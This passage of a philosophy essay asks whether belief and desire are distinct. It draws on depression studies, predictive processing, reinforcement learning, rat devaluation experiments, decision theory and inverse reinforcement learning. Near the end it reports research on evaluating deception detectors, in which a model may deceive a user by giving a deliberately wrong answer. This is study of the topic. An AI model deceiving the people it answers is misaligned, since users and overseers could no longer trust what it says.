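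Apathy may work differently. *Apathy in older adults is associated with selective overweighting of effort* (2026) reports that more apathetic people gave extra weight to effort when choosing between everyday activities, even after the researchers accounted for depressive symptoms and impulsivity. Steward, Culbreth and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of fatigue as well as low mood in *Fatigue Symptoms Influence Effort-Based Decision-Making in Major Depressive Disorder*. They gave 18 depressed and 26 healthy people a choice between an easy mental task for a small reward and a harder one for a larger reward.

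These results suggest that a person can lose motivation without any change in how much she values the outcome. This helps anti-Humeans a little, because it weakens the inference from "she no longer acts" to "she no longer has the desire". But the rewards were things like small payments and apples, and nobody asked the participants whether they thought they ought to make the effort. A closer test would be to ask depressed people how strong an obligation they thought they had to help someone, and then measure how hard they were willing to work to help.

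### People who act only when asked

Brain injuries can also take away nearly all spontaneous action. Schroeder mentions people with temporary damage to areas that organise movement, who later reported that they had felt no impulse to act or even to think. One said she had not spoken because she "had nothing to say". The French neurologist Dominique Laplane described a related condition in patients with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. They might sit doing nothing for hours, but could carry out quite complicated tasks when asked.

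A patient like this who gets dressed on request evidently understands what to do and is physically able to do it. A Humean can suggest that the request triggers a desire to comply while the patient's other desires remain dormant, and an anti-Humean that it triggers a belief that there is a reason to get dressed. One way to test these explanations would be to mention a reason without making a request, for instance by telling the patient that visitors are about to arrive. If this worked as well as asking, a desire to comply would not explain it, but a dormant desire to look respectable still might, so the result would not settle the matter.

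### States that can motivate and states that always do

In *Moral Reasons*, Dancy distinguishes intrinsically motivating states from essentially motivating ones. A state is *intrinsically* motivating if it can motivate without getting that power from another state. It is *essentially* motivating if it can't exist without motivating. Dancy thinks beliefs can be intrinsically motivating without being essentially motivating. For example, the belief that she ought to stand might be enough to motivate the woman on the train when she is well but not when she is depressed.

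If the patients have the moral beliefs they seem to have and no motivation to act on them, these beliefs are not essentially motivating. A belief could still motivate a healthy person in its own right. As with Gregory's two smokers, a Humean will say that a desire makes the difference between the two cases. But whatever made the difference need not have been part of what motivated the woman. A match won't light without oxygen, but striking it is what lights it. Humeans need a similar distinction for desires. An exhausted man may want a clean kitchen, know how to clean it and stay on the sofa, and nobody concludes that people need a third kind of motivating state in addition to belief and desire.

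Whether the missing factor is a desire or a background condition depends on what else the person has lost. If she has become slow to do almost anything, including eating and seeing her friends, the cause is more likely a general condition such as exhaustion. If she has plenty of energy for everything else but no longer helps strangers or feels pleased when things go well for them, she has probably lost a desire. EVR's trouble extended from his work to washing his hair, which fits a general condition better. Stocker's politician, who would still do anything for his family, fits the description of someone who has lost a desire.

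## Prediction and reward in computational models of action

Brain injuries can show which parts of a person's motivation fail together, but not how a healthy brain gets from a belief to an action. A computational model has to specify those steps. Someone who programs a simulated rat to press a lever must decide what the rat stores, how experience changes it and how the result leads to pressing. We can then check whether any component plays the role of a desire, and whether it is separate from the components that represent the world.

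### Acting to make predictions come true

According to predictive processing, a theory that Karl Friston, Andy Clark and others have developed, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive from the senses. If the signals differ from the prediction, the brain can remove the error by revising the prediction, as when someone picks up what looks like a pebble, feels it wriggle and realises that it is a beetle. It can also remove the error by moving the body to change the signals. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of an arm that is already up, and reflexes contract the muscles until those sensations arrive.

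If predictions are enough to explain action, desires seem unnecessary. The standard objection is that a creature that acted only to avoid prediction errors should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because its predictions would always be correct. Real animals leave such rooms, and a Humean will say they do so because they want something outside.

Supporters of the theory reply that critics misunderstand what they mean by "surprise". *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains that surprise depends on the creature's own model, which may include an inborn expectation that it will not run short of water or blood sugar. In this technical sense, most animals would find it very surprising to be stuck in a dark room, even if nothing happened there.

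This works only if the expectation survives the evidence against it. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum call this version of the theory "optimistic" in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*. As the animal in the dark room gets hungrier, it keeps predicting a full stomach, so the errors grow. Precision is the weight that a prediction carries against the incoming signals, and this prediction is too precise to be revised, so the animal can remove the errors only by going out to eat.

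*The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects to calling this optimism, because an animal that sought out dark rooms would also be acting on its expectations, and expecting to sit in the dark is not optimistic. The example also suggests a more serious worry, which is that nothing an animal does could count against the theory unless we can find out what it expects independently of its behavior. If the animal leaves the room, we can say that it expected food, and if it stays, that it expected darkness.

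Junker and colleagues classify the optimistic version as anti-Humean because it uses one kind of state for everything. They do not apply Smith's test for desire, but the stubborn prediction of a full stomach fits it very well, since the prediction persists when the animal's stomach is empty and leads the animal to eat. This suggests that what the theory calls a stubborn prediction is very like a desire. A defender could answer that stubborn predictions are the same kind of state as ordinary ones and differ only in their degree of precision.

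Colin Klein's objection, which Junker and colleagues adopt, counts against this answer. Suppose a woman drinks because of the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". She must not revise it during a long thirsty walk, or she might conclude that she is someone who stays thirsty. But if she learns that the water is contaminated, she should drop the prediction immediately. So she has to keep the prediction despite some evidence and revise it in response to other evidence, and it would need a huge number of built-in exceptions to get every case right. A Humean can say that she stops wanting that water while the rest of her beliefs stay the same.

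People also want things they are sure they will not get. A patient who has to fast before an operation may be certain that she won't eat today and still want to. If wanting to eat is predicting that she will eat, she is making two contradictory predictions. Clark holds that desires are *counterfactual* predictions, about what we would observe if we acted in a certain way. This removes the contradiction, but the patient can predict equally well what would happen if she ate and if she didn't. Something has to make one of these predictions matter more to her. Clark says that precision does, but then precision measures how strongly a prediction moves her, not just how reliable it is. Junker and colleagues similarly warn that if an agent can adjust precision as it sees fit, desire has come in "through the back door".

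### A separate set of preferences

In 2015 Friston and colleagues introduced models that choose between whole plans. Junker and colleagues call this version "preference" predictive processing. The system scores each plan by its expected free energy:

expected free energy = expected ambiguity + risk

Plans with lower scores are more likely to win. The ambiguity term penalises plans that would leave the system uncertain, so it encourages exploration. The risk term measures how far the outcomes that the system expects from a plan are from the outcomes it prefers, and this is the only place where preferences come in. In the usual mathematical form:

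risk = the sum, over every outcome *o*, of P(*o* given the plan) × ln [P(*o* given the plan) / P*(*o*)]

Here P is what the system expects, and P* is a second set of probabilities, with higher values for outcomes the system prefers. Suppose the thirsty walker's P* is 0.9 for finding water and 0.1 for finding none. She thinks her chance of finding water is 0.8 if she climbs down to the stream and 0.1 if she stays on the path. The risk is about 0.04 for climbing down and 1.76 for staying, so if the two plans are equally ambiguous, she will probably climb down.

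Hearing that the stream is dry changes her expectations but not her preferences. A companion with the same expectations but the opposite preferences would stay on the path, since for him the risk of staying is 0. Expectations and preferences can therefore vary independently, as the Humean thesis of separability requires.

The programs also store expectations and preferences separately. Table A records what the system expects to observe in each state, table B records how its actions change the state, and table C holds the preferred outcomes. Junker and colleagues imagine a system that prefers seeing red and explores a world in which everything is blue. The system learns to expect blue wherever it goes, but table C stays the same, so it still prefers red.

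Friston and colleagues describe the preferences in table C as "prior beliefs" about what the system will observe. Junker and colleagues reply that in this literature a "belief" is any probability distribution, and that whether a distribution resembles an ordinary belief depends on what it does in the program. The program uses table C as a standard for judging plans and does not correct it when observations differ from it, so they think the table contains desires.

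Storing the two sets of states separately is not enough for this, because a program might still change both in the same way. In simulations that Noor Sajid and colleagues published in 2021, a system learned its preferences by counting the outcomes it observed. Junker and colleagues compare it to a visitor in an Italian village who orders at random, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, decides that he must like spaghetti, and eats it every night from then on. When the simulated system ran into obstacles more often than it reached its goal, it learned to prefer the obstacles. Both its preferences and its expectations came from the same evidence, so it would be hard for it to like one thing and expect another. Real diners can dislike a dish after one bite, however often they are served it. Junker and colleagues conclude that preferences need their own learning rule.

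Some of Friston's supporters argue that the brain can't contain desires or goals, because every system that lasts must minimise surprise or appear to do so. But if this principle means only that we can *describe* such systems this way, it applies to rocks and oil drops too. Junker and colleagues point out that it then places no limits on the mechanism inside a particular system, which could include desires.

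The preference version shows that predictive processing favours anti-Humeans less than people on both sides had assumed, but it does less to refute other anti-Humean views. Junker and colleagues use "desire" broadly enough to include the judgement that an action is dutiful. Gregory could therefore say that some entries in table C are beliefs about reasons. May could say that Roberta's table changed when she concluded that she ought to help the workers. Whether such changes happen depends on the rule for updating C, which most of these models do not specify.

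### Learning what an action is worth

Reinforcement learning supplies a rule of this kind. A system takes an action, receives a reward, which is just a number, and finds itself in a new situation. The reward function fixes what each outcome earns. Many systems also store a value, Q, for each action in each situation, which estimates the total reward that will follow from taking it. In a method called Q-learning, the system updates this value after each action:

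new Q = Q + α(r + γ max Q′ − Q)

Q is the old value of the action, r is the reward it has just brought, and max Q′ is the highest value the system has stored for any action available in the new situation. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The part in brackets is the error in the old estimate, and the learning rate α determines how much of that error the system corrects in each update.

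Suppose a simulated rat gets food worth 1 whenever it presses a lever, and no later reward follows. If α is 0.5 and Q starts at 0, the first press raises Q to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. The second raises it to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. Further presses bring it closer to 1.

Now suppose the rat has to push open a door to reach the lever. Pushing the door brings no reward itself, but it leads to a place where the best available action has a value of 0.75. If γ is 0.9, the value of pushing the door rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.34. Butlin (2022) explains in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that credit for a reward passes back in this way through the actions that led to it. In *Reinforcement learning*, Haas gives the example of making coffee. Drinking it may be rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but it has a high expected value because it leads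 to the coffee.

### Is a learned value a belief or a desire?

Q is like a belief in some ways, because it is an estimate that can be too high or too low and the system corrects it after errors. If the lever stops producing food, Q falls from 0.75 to 0.375 after a single press. But Q also guides action, as a desire does. Apart from occasional experiments, the system takes the action with the highest Q, so anything that raises the value of pressing makes it press more. Q therefore looks like a besire, because the same stored number both responds to evidence about reward and moves the system to press.

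A Humean can instead treat Q as a belief about how much reward an action will bring, and the reward function as the desire. Two systems that explore the same maze with different reward functions will end up acting differently, just as two people with the same evidence and different intrinsic desires will. The update rule gives some support to the Humean thesis that beliefs alone cannot produce desires. If every Q starts at 0 and every reward is 0, the error is always 0, and no amount of experience will make the system favour one action over another. This inference from the rule shows that the system's preferences need some source besides facts about the maze, but it does not show that the source is one of the system's own desires.

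The main problem for this reading is that the reward function is usually absent once training ends. Butlin describes a program that learned to play Atari video games, with changes in the game's score as its reward. Engineers often train such a program until it plays well enough and then run it without further learning. Someone could then delete the code that calculated the rewards, and the program would go on making the same moves. A Humean desire is supposed to help explain an action when it happens, so a reward function that no longer exists can't be one.

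A program that learned to approach food and one that learned to avoid it both follow the rule "take the action with the highest Q", but with different Q values. A Humean could say that the desire for reward remains in this rule. If the rule counts as a desire, though, it is about as uninformative as the "desire-like" state that Copp and Sobel let a Humean ascribe to every rational person.

Another possibility is that the learned values are themselves the desires, and that reward only edits them. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* develops this idea for systems that also have a world model. In its example, an agent gives a situation 10 points of desire, the reward turns out to be −5, and the learning process lowers the desire. Such an agent has goals, but getting reward is generally not one of them.

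The essay makes this plausible with a human example. A man who prefers chocolate ice cream may not mind if his brain gradually makes him prefer strawberry, but he would mind very much if it gradually made him stop loving his children. If he wanted only reward, it is hard to see why the second change should bother him, since he could get reward from something else afterwards.

On Haas's own account, to desire something is to attribute reward or expected value to it, usually without being aware of doing so. She presents this as an improvement on Timothy Schroeder's theory, which covers only intrinsic desires and so leaves out instrumental ones, such as the desire to grind the coffee. She also suggests that philosophers might eventually replace the notion of desire with the technical concepts of reward and expected value.

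If Haas is right, some desires are also forecasts that can be mistaken, which is not how Humeans usually describe desires. But they can reply that wanting to grind the beans is only an instrumental desire that derives from a more basic one.

This reply works better for animals than for machines. Haas points out that in machine learning a researcher decides what to reward, whereas nothing in an animal's surroundings assigns rewards. When an animal eats an apple, its own brain has to turn the taste into a reward. How brains do this is still debated, but an animal has an internal source of reward that it can keep using for life, while the Atari program has no such source after training.

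### What happens when the food loses its worth

Q also does not record what the reward was. The simulated rat's value of 0.75 for pressing would be the same whether the lever had produced sugar, water or anything else equally rewarding. This matters if the sugar becomes worthless.

A rat that plans with a world model represents that pressing the lever produces sugar and, separately, how good sugar is. If sugar makes the rat ill and the value it assigns to sugar drops from 1 to −1, it can work out that pressing is now worth −1 and stop immediately. A rat that relies on stored Q values will go on pressing, because its stored value for pressing is still 0.75. It has to press and get the sugar again before that value falls to 0.75 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0.75) = −0.125.

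Psychologists had been using this difference to study real rats for years. They train a rat to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, they let it eat the food and inject it with lithium chloride to make it ill. Finally, they let it press the lever again but give it no food. Nelson (2006) explains in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* that a rat given food during this test could learn that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, so a drop in pressing would not show what it already knew. All rats press less when the food stops, so the experimenters compare the averse rats with others that have no aversion.

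Early results conflicted on whether rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. In 1980 Christopher Adams trained rats for five days with sucrose pellets. In one session every press earned a pellet, and in four half-hour sessions a press earned one only about once a minute. He then gave some of the rats an aversion to the pellets. These rats pressed as much as the others when no pellets came, but less when the pellets returned, which showed that the aversion was real and that they had been pressing for food they no longer wanted. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson reported the opposite in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, where rats with the aversion pressed less even though the test provided no pellets.

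Psychologists call the first pattern habit and the second goal-directed action. Practice tends to turn goal-directed action into habit, but the amount of practice is not the only factor. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes experiments in which pressing earned pellets only during a 30-second tone. After 4, 22 or even 66 sessions, rats still pressed less if they had acquired an aversion to the pellets. The longest training included about 1,054 rewarded presses, while rats that can press at any time may form a habit after about 360. Habits did develop when every tone brought at least one pellet, but not when only half of them did. Bouton suggests that rats stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable.

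Habits are also reversible. Moving the rat to a different cage, or giving it an unexpected reward, can make its pressing depend again on whether it wants the food. The rat's knowledge of what the lever produces must have survived while the habit controlled its pressing, so an animal can have both kinds of system at once.

The habitual rats are not a counterexample to the Humean theory, because a rat that works for food it would refuse to eat is probably not acting for a reason, any more than someone who flicks a light switch during a power cut. The goal-directed rats fit the theory well, because their pressing depends on both what they think the lever does and how much they want the food. The experimenters changed how much the rats wanted the food without changing what they thought the lever did.

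Learning that illness follows sucrose may not be enough to change a rat's desire for it. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, report earlier experiments in which thirsty rats became ill once after drinking sucrose solution. Rats that then tasted the solution again pressed less in the test, but the others pressed as much as before. Robert Rescorla, however, got rats to press less without letting them taste the food again.

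Balleine and colleagues suspected that the answer depended on how close an action was to the food. They trained 16 rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. Eight rats got the injection immediately afterwards. The other eight got it six hours later, too late for them to connect the illness with the sucrose. In a test the next day without sucrose, the first group did less of the final action than the second group, but just as much of the initial one. In a further experiment, rats that had tasted the sucrose again after their illness did less of the initial action too.

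So even a goal-directed rat can have learned enough to avoid the last step towards the sucrose while still taking the first. One explanation, which goes beyond what the experiments show, is that such a rat plans with a stored estimate of how good sucrose is, which only tasting it corrects. Humeans might welcome this, because the rat's desire then responds to how things taste and not just to what the rat learns about them. But people can be put off oysters just by hearing that they are contaminated, so the finding may not extend to us.

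### Which learning systems act for reasons?

It is unclear whether any of these programs act for reasons, or are even agents. Butlin argues that a system is an agent if it has learned to produce its outputs because of what they lead to. By this standard, AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, is not an agent, because during training it received the right answer for each picture and its own answers had no effect on which picture came next. The Atari program is an agent, since its moves affect what appears on the screen next and it learned to make moves that led to higher scores later.

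On this view, whether a program is an agent depends on its history as well as its behaviour. A program could learn from a list of correct answers to copy every move of the Atari player. Butlin denies that it would be an agent, because its learning did not depend on the moves' consequences. For the same reason, he thinks that a program that was an agent during training remains one after it stops learning.

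Butlin compares learning with natural selection, which can give an organ a function because of what organs of that kind did in the past. The comparison suggests how a trained program might be related to the missing reward function. People like sugar because liking it helped their ancestors survive and have children, but someone eating cake need not want children. Similarly, the Atari program makes its moves because such moves raised the score during training. That may be enough to give it a goal in Butlin's sense without giving it a present desire for points separate from its Q values.

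Being an agent is less demanding than acting for reasons. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that the systems that can act for reasons are those that use a model of their environment to search ahead. One of his examples of planning is R-Max, an algorithm that keeps one table of what each action is likely to lead to and another of how much reward to expect in each state. It works through the possible sequences of actions for a fixed number of steps, then starts on the best one.

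R-Max looks like a Humean agent because it stores its beliefs in one table and its desires in another, the reward table. If the food at the end of a corridor becomes worthless, R-Max can change one entry in the reward table without changing its map of the corridors. The reward table also remains after training ends, even if the reward function is no longer available.

But R-Max learns its reward table from experience, just as it learns its map. If the table lists a reward of 1 for a state that turns out to earn 0, R-Max changes the entry. An anti-Humean could therefore say that the map contains beliefs about what actions lead to, that the reward table contains beliefs about which results are rewarding, and that together these beliefs are enough to move the system. The Humean will answer that only the reward table ranks the results, which makes its entries desires however R-Max acquired them.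 Stopping the learning does not settle the matter, because both the map and the reward table would then persist whatever happened, as Smith says desires do.

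## Whether behaviour fixes what an agent believes and wants

R-Max has two tables that we can inspect and argue about. We usually can't inspect people in this way, so we infer what they believe and want from what they choose. But even if we knew every preference of a perfectly rational person, we might not be able to separate her beliefs from her desires.

### Trading credence for value

Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used in his proof, describes a person by her credences and by how desirable she finds each proposition. Suppose we know neither, but for any two propositions we know which she would rather learn was true. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, discusses two theorems about this situation. One gives conditions under which some pair of credences and values fits her preferences. The other describes all the pairs that fit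 equally well. If P gives her credences and V her values, so do:

P′(X) = P(X) × (cV(X) + d)

V′(X) = (aV(X) + b) / (cV(X) + d)

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, states the conditions on the four constants:

- ad − bc must be greater than 0, which keeps the new values in the same order as the old ones.
- cV(T) + d must equal 1, where T is a proposition that is certain to be true. This makes the new credences add up to 1.
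- cV(X) + d must be greater than 0 for every X she considers, so that no credence becomes zero or negative.

Suppose a woman is waiting to hear whether she got a job. On one description, she thinks an offer and a rejection are equally likely, and she values an offer at 1 and a rejection at −1. Let a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1.

| News | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 × 1.5 = 3/4 | 1/1.5 = 2/3 |
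| Rejection | 1/2 | −1 | 1/2 × 0.5 = 1/4 | −1/0.5 = −2 |

On the new description, she is fairly confident of getting the job, but a rejection would be much worse for her than an offer would be good. Her position before she hears is still worth 0, since 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × (−2) = 0. So on both descriptions she would most like to hear of an offer, next prefer to hear nothing, and least like to hear of a rejection. If c is −0.5 instead, her credence in an offer is only 1/4, and an offer would be worth 2 to her. Any c between −1 and 1 will do, so her credence in an offer could be any number between 0 and 1.

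Three items are too few to fix the numbers, but adding more would not fix them. Bolker's theorem assumes that she can divide every proposition into more specific ones, such as an offer with a long commute and an offer without one, and that she ranks them all. The freedom remains even then, because the new credences and values average in the same way as the old ones, however finely she divides the possibilities. Watching her learn does not help either. If she hears that the interviewers liked her and conditionalises on this, the two descriptions will still agree about all her preferences.

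This freedom extends only to propositions that she would welcome or regret. If a proposition is exactly as desirable as a certainty, cV(X) + d is 1, and her credence in it is the same on every description. For example, if she doesn't care whether it rained in Lima yesterday, her preferences can settle how likely she thinks it is that it rained.

Some of the alternative descriptions are also very odd. In an example from the essay *probability is real and value is complex*, a traveller has to take a left or a right path. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (worth 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the right path leads to a nice village (0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). She thinks all four combinations of world and path are equally likely, so her choice of path is no evidence about which world she is in. Applying the same constants as before makes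 her credence in Left World 2/3 given that she goes left and 2/7 given that she goes right. She still prefers to go left, but under this description she seems to think her choice is evidence about which world she is in.

One reader of the essay called the result "a cool mathematical trick" and asked why it should be anything more. The traveller's case partly supports this complaint, because we have good reason not to ascribe such strange beliefs to her. But that reason comes from our views about what people sensibly believe, not from her preferences.

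### When the split is unique

One of at least three ways to remove the freedom is for her preferences to be unbounded, so that for any number, however large, she considers something at least that good and something at least that bad. Any c other than 0 would then make some credence negative, so c must be 0. This fixes her credences, and her values can change only in their unit and zero point, as temperatures do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, thinks there are compelling reasons for rational people not to have unbounded preferences.

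Leonard Savage's decision theory gets a unique answer by requiring many more preferences. The person has to rank every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, including those she thinks impossible. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* gives the example of an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and to an alien attack if it doesn't.

Savage's method also needs outcomes that are worth the same to the agent whatever else happens. Suppose the woman is indifferent between winning £10 if she gets the job and winning £10 if she doesn't. This suggests she thinks an offer and a rejection are equally likely, but only if £10 is worth the same to her in both cases. If she would need the money more after a rejection, she must think a rejection less likely than an offer.

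Joyce prefers to add facts about confidence directly. If we know which of any two propositions an agent is more confident in, and these comparisons fit her preferences in certain ways, only one probability function will represent both the comparisons and the preferences. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* also derives a unique probability function from preferences and comparisons of confidence. Joyce rejects the older view that a rational person has only the beliefs that her preferences reveal. He points out that a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think some events unlikely and treat some things as evidence for others.

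A Humean should like this example, since it describes beliefs without any desires. But Joyce gets a unique answer by assuming that confidence is something over and above preference, so he can't use that answer as evidence for the assumption. We also need a way to find out how confident the woman is, and if we ask her, we have to assume that she wants to tell us the truth.

### One choice, opposite goals

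Bolker's theorem assumes that people are rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption and find far more freedom in how to interpret behaviour. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a "planner", which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. They assume that we already know the agent's whole policy, which is what it would do in every situation, so we can't learn anything from further observation.

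Suppose a man can press a button for tea or a button for coffee, and always gets tea. At least three descriptions fit.

| Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | What he gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Chooses the highest reward | Tea |
| −1 | 0 | Chooses the lowest reward | Tea |
| 0 | 0 | Chooses tea whatever the rewards are | Tea |

A man who presses a button and gets tea may like tea and be good at getting it, hate tea and always fail to avoid it, or not care. If we swap the buttons and he still gets tea, he isn't just pressing the left button out of habit. But all three descriptions in the table predict that he will follow the tea to its new button. The experiments on rats have the same limitation, because they show that a rat wants food less only if we assume that rats pursue what they want.

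A planner can ignore rewards, so every reward function fits every policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call this part of the proof trivial. Their more surprising claim is that the natural remedy, choosing the simplest description, doesn't help. They measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that specifies a planner and a reward function can also work out the resulting policy. A few more lines then turn that policy into a planner that always follows it, with a reward of 0 for everything. So the third kind of description is always about as simple as the simplest one that fits. Adding two minus signs also turns the first kind into the second, with almost no difference in length.

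The description we would consider correct is probably more complex than these, because it has to specify exactly how biased the person is and in which situations. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. Their simplicity results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the correct description is just "0".

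Armstrong and Mindermann compare their conclusion to Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, because what a man wants to drink is a fact about him, not about what ought to happen. But they are right that something besides observation has to connect his behaviour to his wants. They infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

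Such assumptions are easy to suggest. When Armstrong posted an informal version of the argument, one reader said he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. If we assume he did not want to be stabbed, this shows that he is not perfectly bad at getting what he wants. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to rule out, but that a huge number of wrong ones would remain, and that nobody had stated the assumptions in enough detail to single out the right one.

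Michael Smith's account of desire contains an assumption of this kind. If wanting tea is being disposed to do whatever you believe will get you tea, nobody could hate tea and be perfectly disposed to get it. This seems right about the second row of the table. Engineers often write programs that minimise a "cost" instead of maximising a reward, and no one thinks these programs are trying to fail. But we can't use Smith's account to work out which of a person's less consistent choices are mistakes. A man who keeps buying lottery tickets might overestimate his chances, or he might enjoy the suspense.

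### What later results have settled

More recent work mostly keeps the assumption that agents are at least roughly rational, and examines what else we need to know to infer their beliefs and goals. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that we can infer someone's beliefs if we know their goals. For example, by assuming that professional tennis players want to win, researchers can work out how effective the players think their different serves are. We can also partly infer goals from behaviour by assuming that people's beliefs are correct. But if that assumption is false, the goals we infer will be wrong even when they fit the behaviour perfectly.

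Even if an agent has correct beliefs and plans well, its behaviour does not fix its reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that behaviour determines the reward function only up to a "potential", which is a number attached to each state. Suppose we add a reward whenever a robot enters the kitchen and take the same amount away whenever it leaves. These changes cancel out (with an adjustment if later rewards count for less), so the robot has no reason to behave differently. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general states and actions, and shows that we can also change the rewards for things the agent never does.

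The rewards may no longer cancel if actions come to have different effects, so two robots that had always behaved identically could then act differently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2021 proof that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments fixes its rewards up to a constant. These observations do not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because their agent's policy already covers every situation. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) also has to assume that some players are approximately optimal.

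Fixing the goal does not determine the beliefs either. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider a system that chooses between two treatments and always tries to get the best average outcome. It knows the exact success rates in ordinary patients, which are 40% for the first treatment and 60% for the second. They ask which treatment it would choose for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a healthy level.

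Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the causes of the disease that both fit everything the system has observed. In one, the first treatment would work for one-fifth of the new patients and the second for four-fifths. In the other, the first would work for four-fifths and the second for two-fifths. We can't tell from the system's behaviour which model it uses, so we can't predict its choice. In other cases, they can rule out some choices. They also prove that we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system regards its own decisions as harmful or unfair.

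*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) starts instead with a person whose beliefs we can model and who gives feedback on what a system does. It defines the ambiguity that may remain about her values and shows that this ambiguity does not depend on what those values are.

Language models are a harder case, because we are unsure of both their goals and their beliefs. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, treat beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets us predict the third. (This Smith is a Google DeepMind researcher, not the philosopher.) We can usually assume that animals want to eat, escape, fight or mate, and infer what they believe from what they do. With a language model we have only its actions, so attributions of belief and desire are "very underdetermined".

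In one of their examples, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help him make a biological weapon and a wrong one will stop him, and demands a single-letter answer. A model that would normally get the question right gives the wrong letter. It may believe him and want to deceive him, or it may take his message as an instruction to answer wrongly. The model they tested, Gemma 3, often then explained that it was trying to disrupt his plan, which makes deception less likely. But this inference also relies on an assumption about goals, that a model trying to deceive him would have kept quiet.

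### Is there a fact to discover?

Some facts about what an agent believes and wants may not show in its behaviour, though we could discover them by looking inside the agent. Some philosophers think that believing something requires an internal structure that represents it, such as a sentence in a language of thought. On this view, the Humean claim that belief and desire are distinct is a hypothesis about how minds are built. It could be true of people and false of a machine that behaved exactly like them. Smith and colleagues imagine storing all of a language model's answers in a lookup table. The table would give the same answers as the model, but it would not produce them by combining two kinds of internal state.

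But looking inside an agent is not always enough to tell what it wants. Armstrong describes a simple agent that presses one button until someone presses a switch, and then presses another button instead. The agent may want to press the first button, and the switch overrides that desire. It may want to press the second, and the switch removes whatever was preventing it. Or the switch may change what it wants. We already know the agent's entire program, so looking further inside cannot tell us which description is right. Internal evidence can help only if we have already decided what would make something inside an agent a desire, which is what Humeans and anti-Humeans were arguing about when they discussed R-Max.

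The opposite conclusion is that there is no fact about what an agent believes and wants beyond the best interpretation of its behaviour. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. Smith and colleagues adopt this view for practical purposes. The view makes part of the Humean theory easy to establish, because if we interpret people by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, every action we explain will involve a desire that we ascribed.

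Separability faces a more serious problem. Once we have chosen a description of the woman waiting for news, we can imagine someone with the same credences and different values. But we can also redescribe her as more confident and more afraid of rejection without anything about her changing. Her credences and values are then more like a town's distances north and east of some point, which both change if we turn the grid on the map, than like two objects. This is hard to reconcile with Hume's "distinct existences". It doesn't help anti-Humeans much either, since every description in Bolker's theorem still includes values as well as credences.

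There may also be a partial fact, made up of whatever all the best interpretations agree on. In *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, Elliott (2021) defends Lewis's claim that many different systems of belief and desire will fit everything a person senses and chooses. Lewis's solution was to allow only "eligible" systems, a restriction that would presumably exclude the traveller's strange beliefs about the golden city. If several systems are still tied for best, the usual view is that the truth is indeterminate between them. In an everyday example from Smith and colleagues, someone who has forgotten his keycard believes he left it at home, but there may be no fact about whether he believes he left it on the bed or in a coat pocket.

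On this view, belief and desire could be distinct without an exact boundary between them, as hills and valleys are. Every description of the woman implies that she would rather have the job, but the descriptions differ on whether she expects to get it. A Humean can accept this much indeterminacy, because it concerns only how strong her beliefs and desires are.

The problem would be more serious if the best interpretations also disagreed about which *kind* of state moves someone. Bolker's theorem does not show that they do, but the walker who drinks every hour because she thinks she ought to might be an example. She could be described as moved by a belief or as moved by a desire to stay healthy. If both descriptions fitted everything about her equally well, including what happens in her brain, neither the Humean nor the anti-Humean would be right about her.

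## Beliefs and desires in language models

Language models are neural networks trained to continue text, and companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude on them. Some systems that use a language model also record goals and beliefs in ordinary sentences that anyone can read. Without such a record, any beliefs and desires a model has must be spread across billions of numbers.

### Goals and beliefs written down

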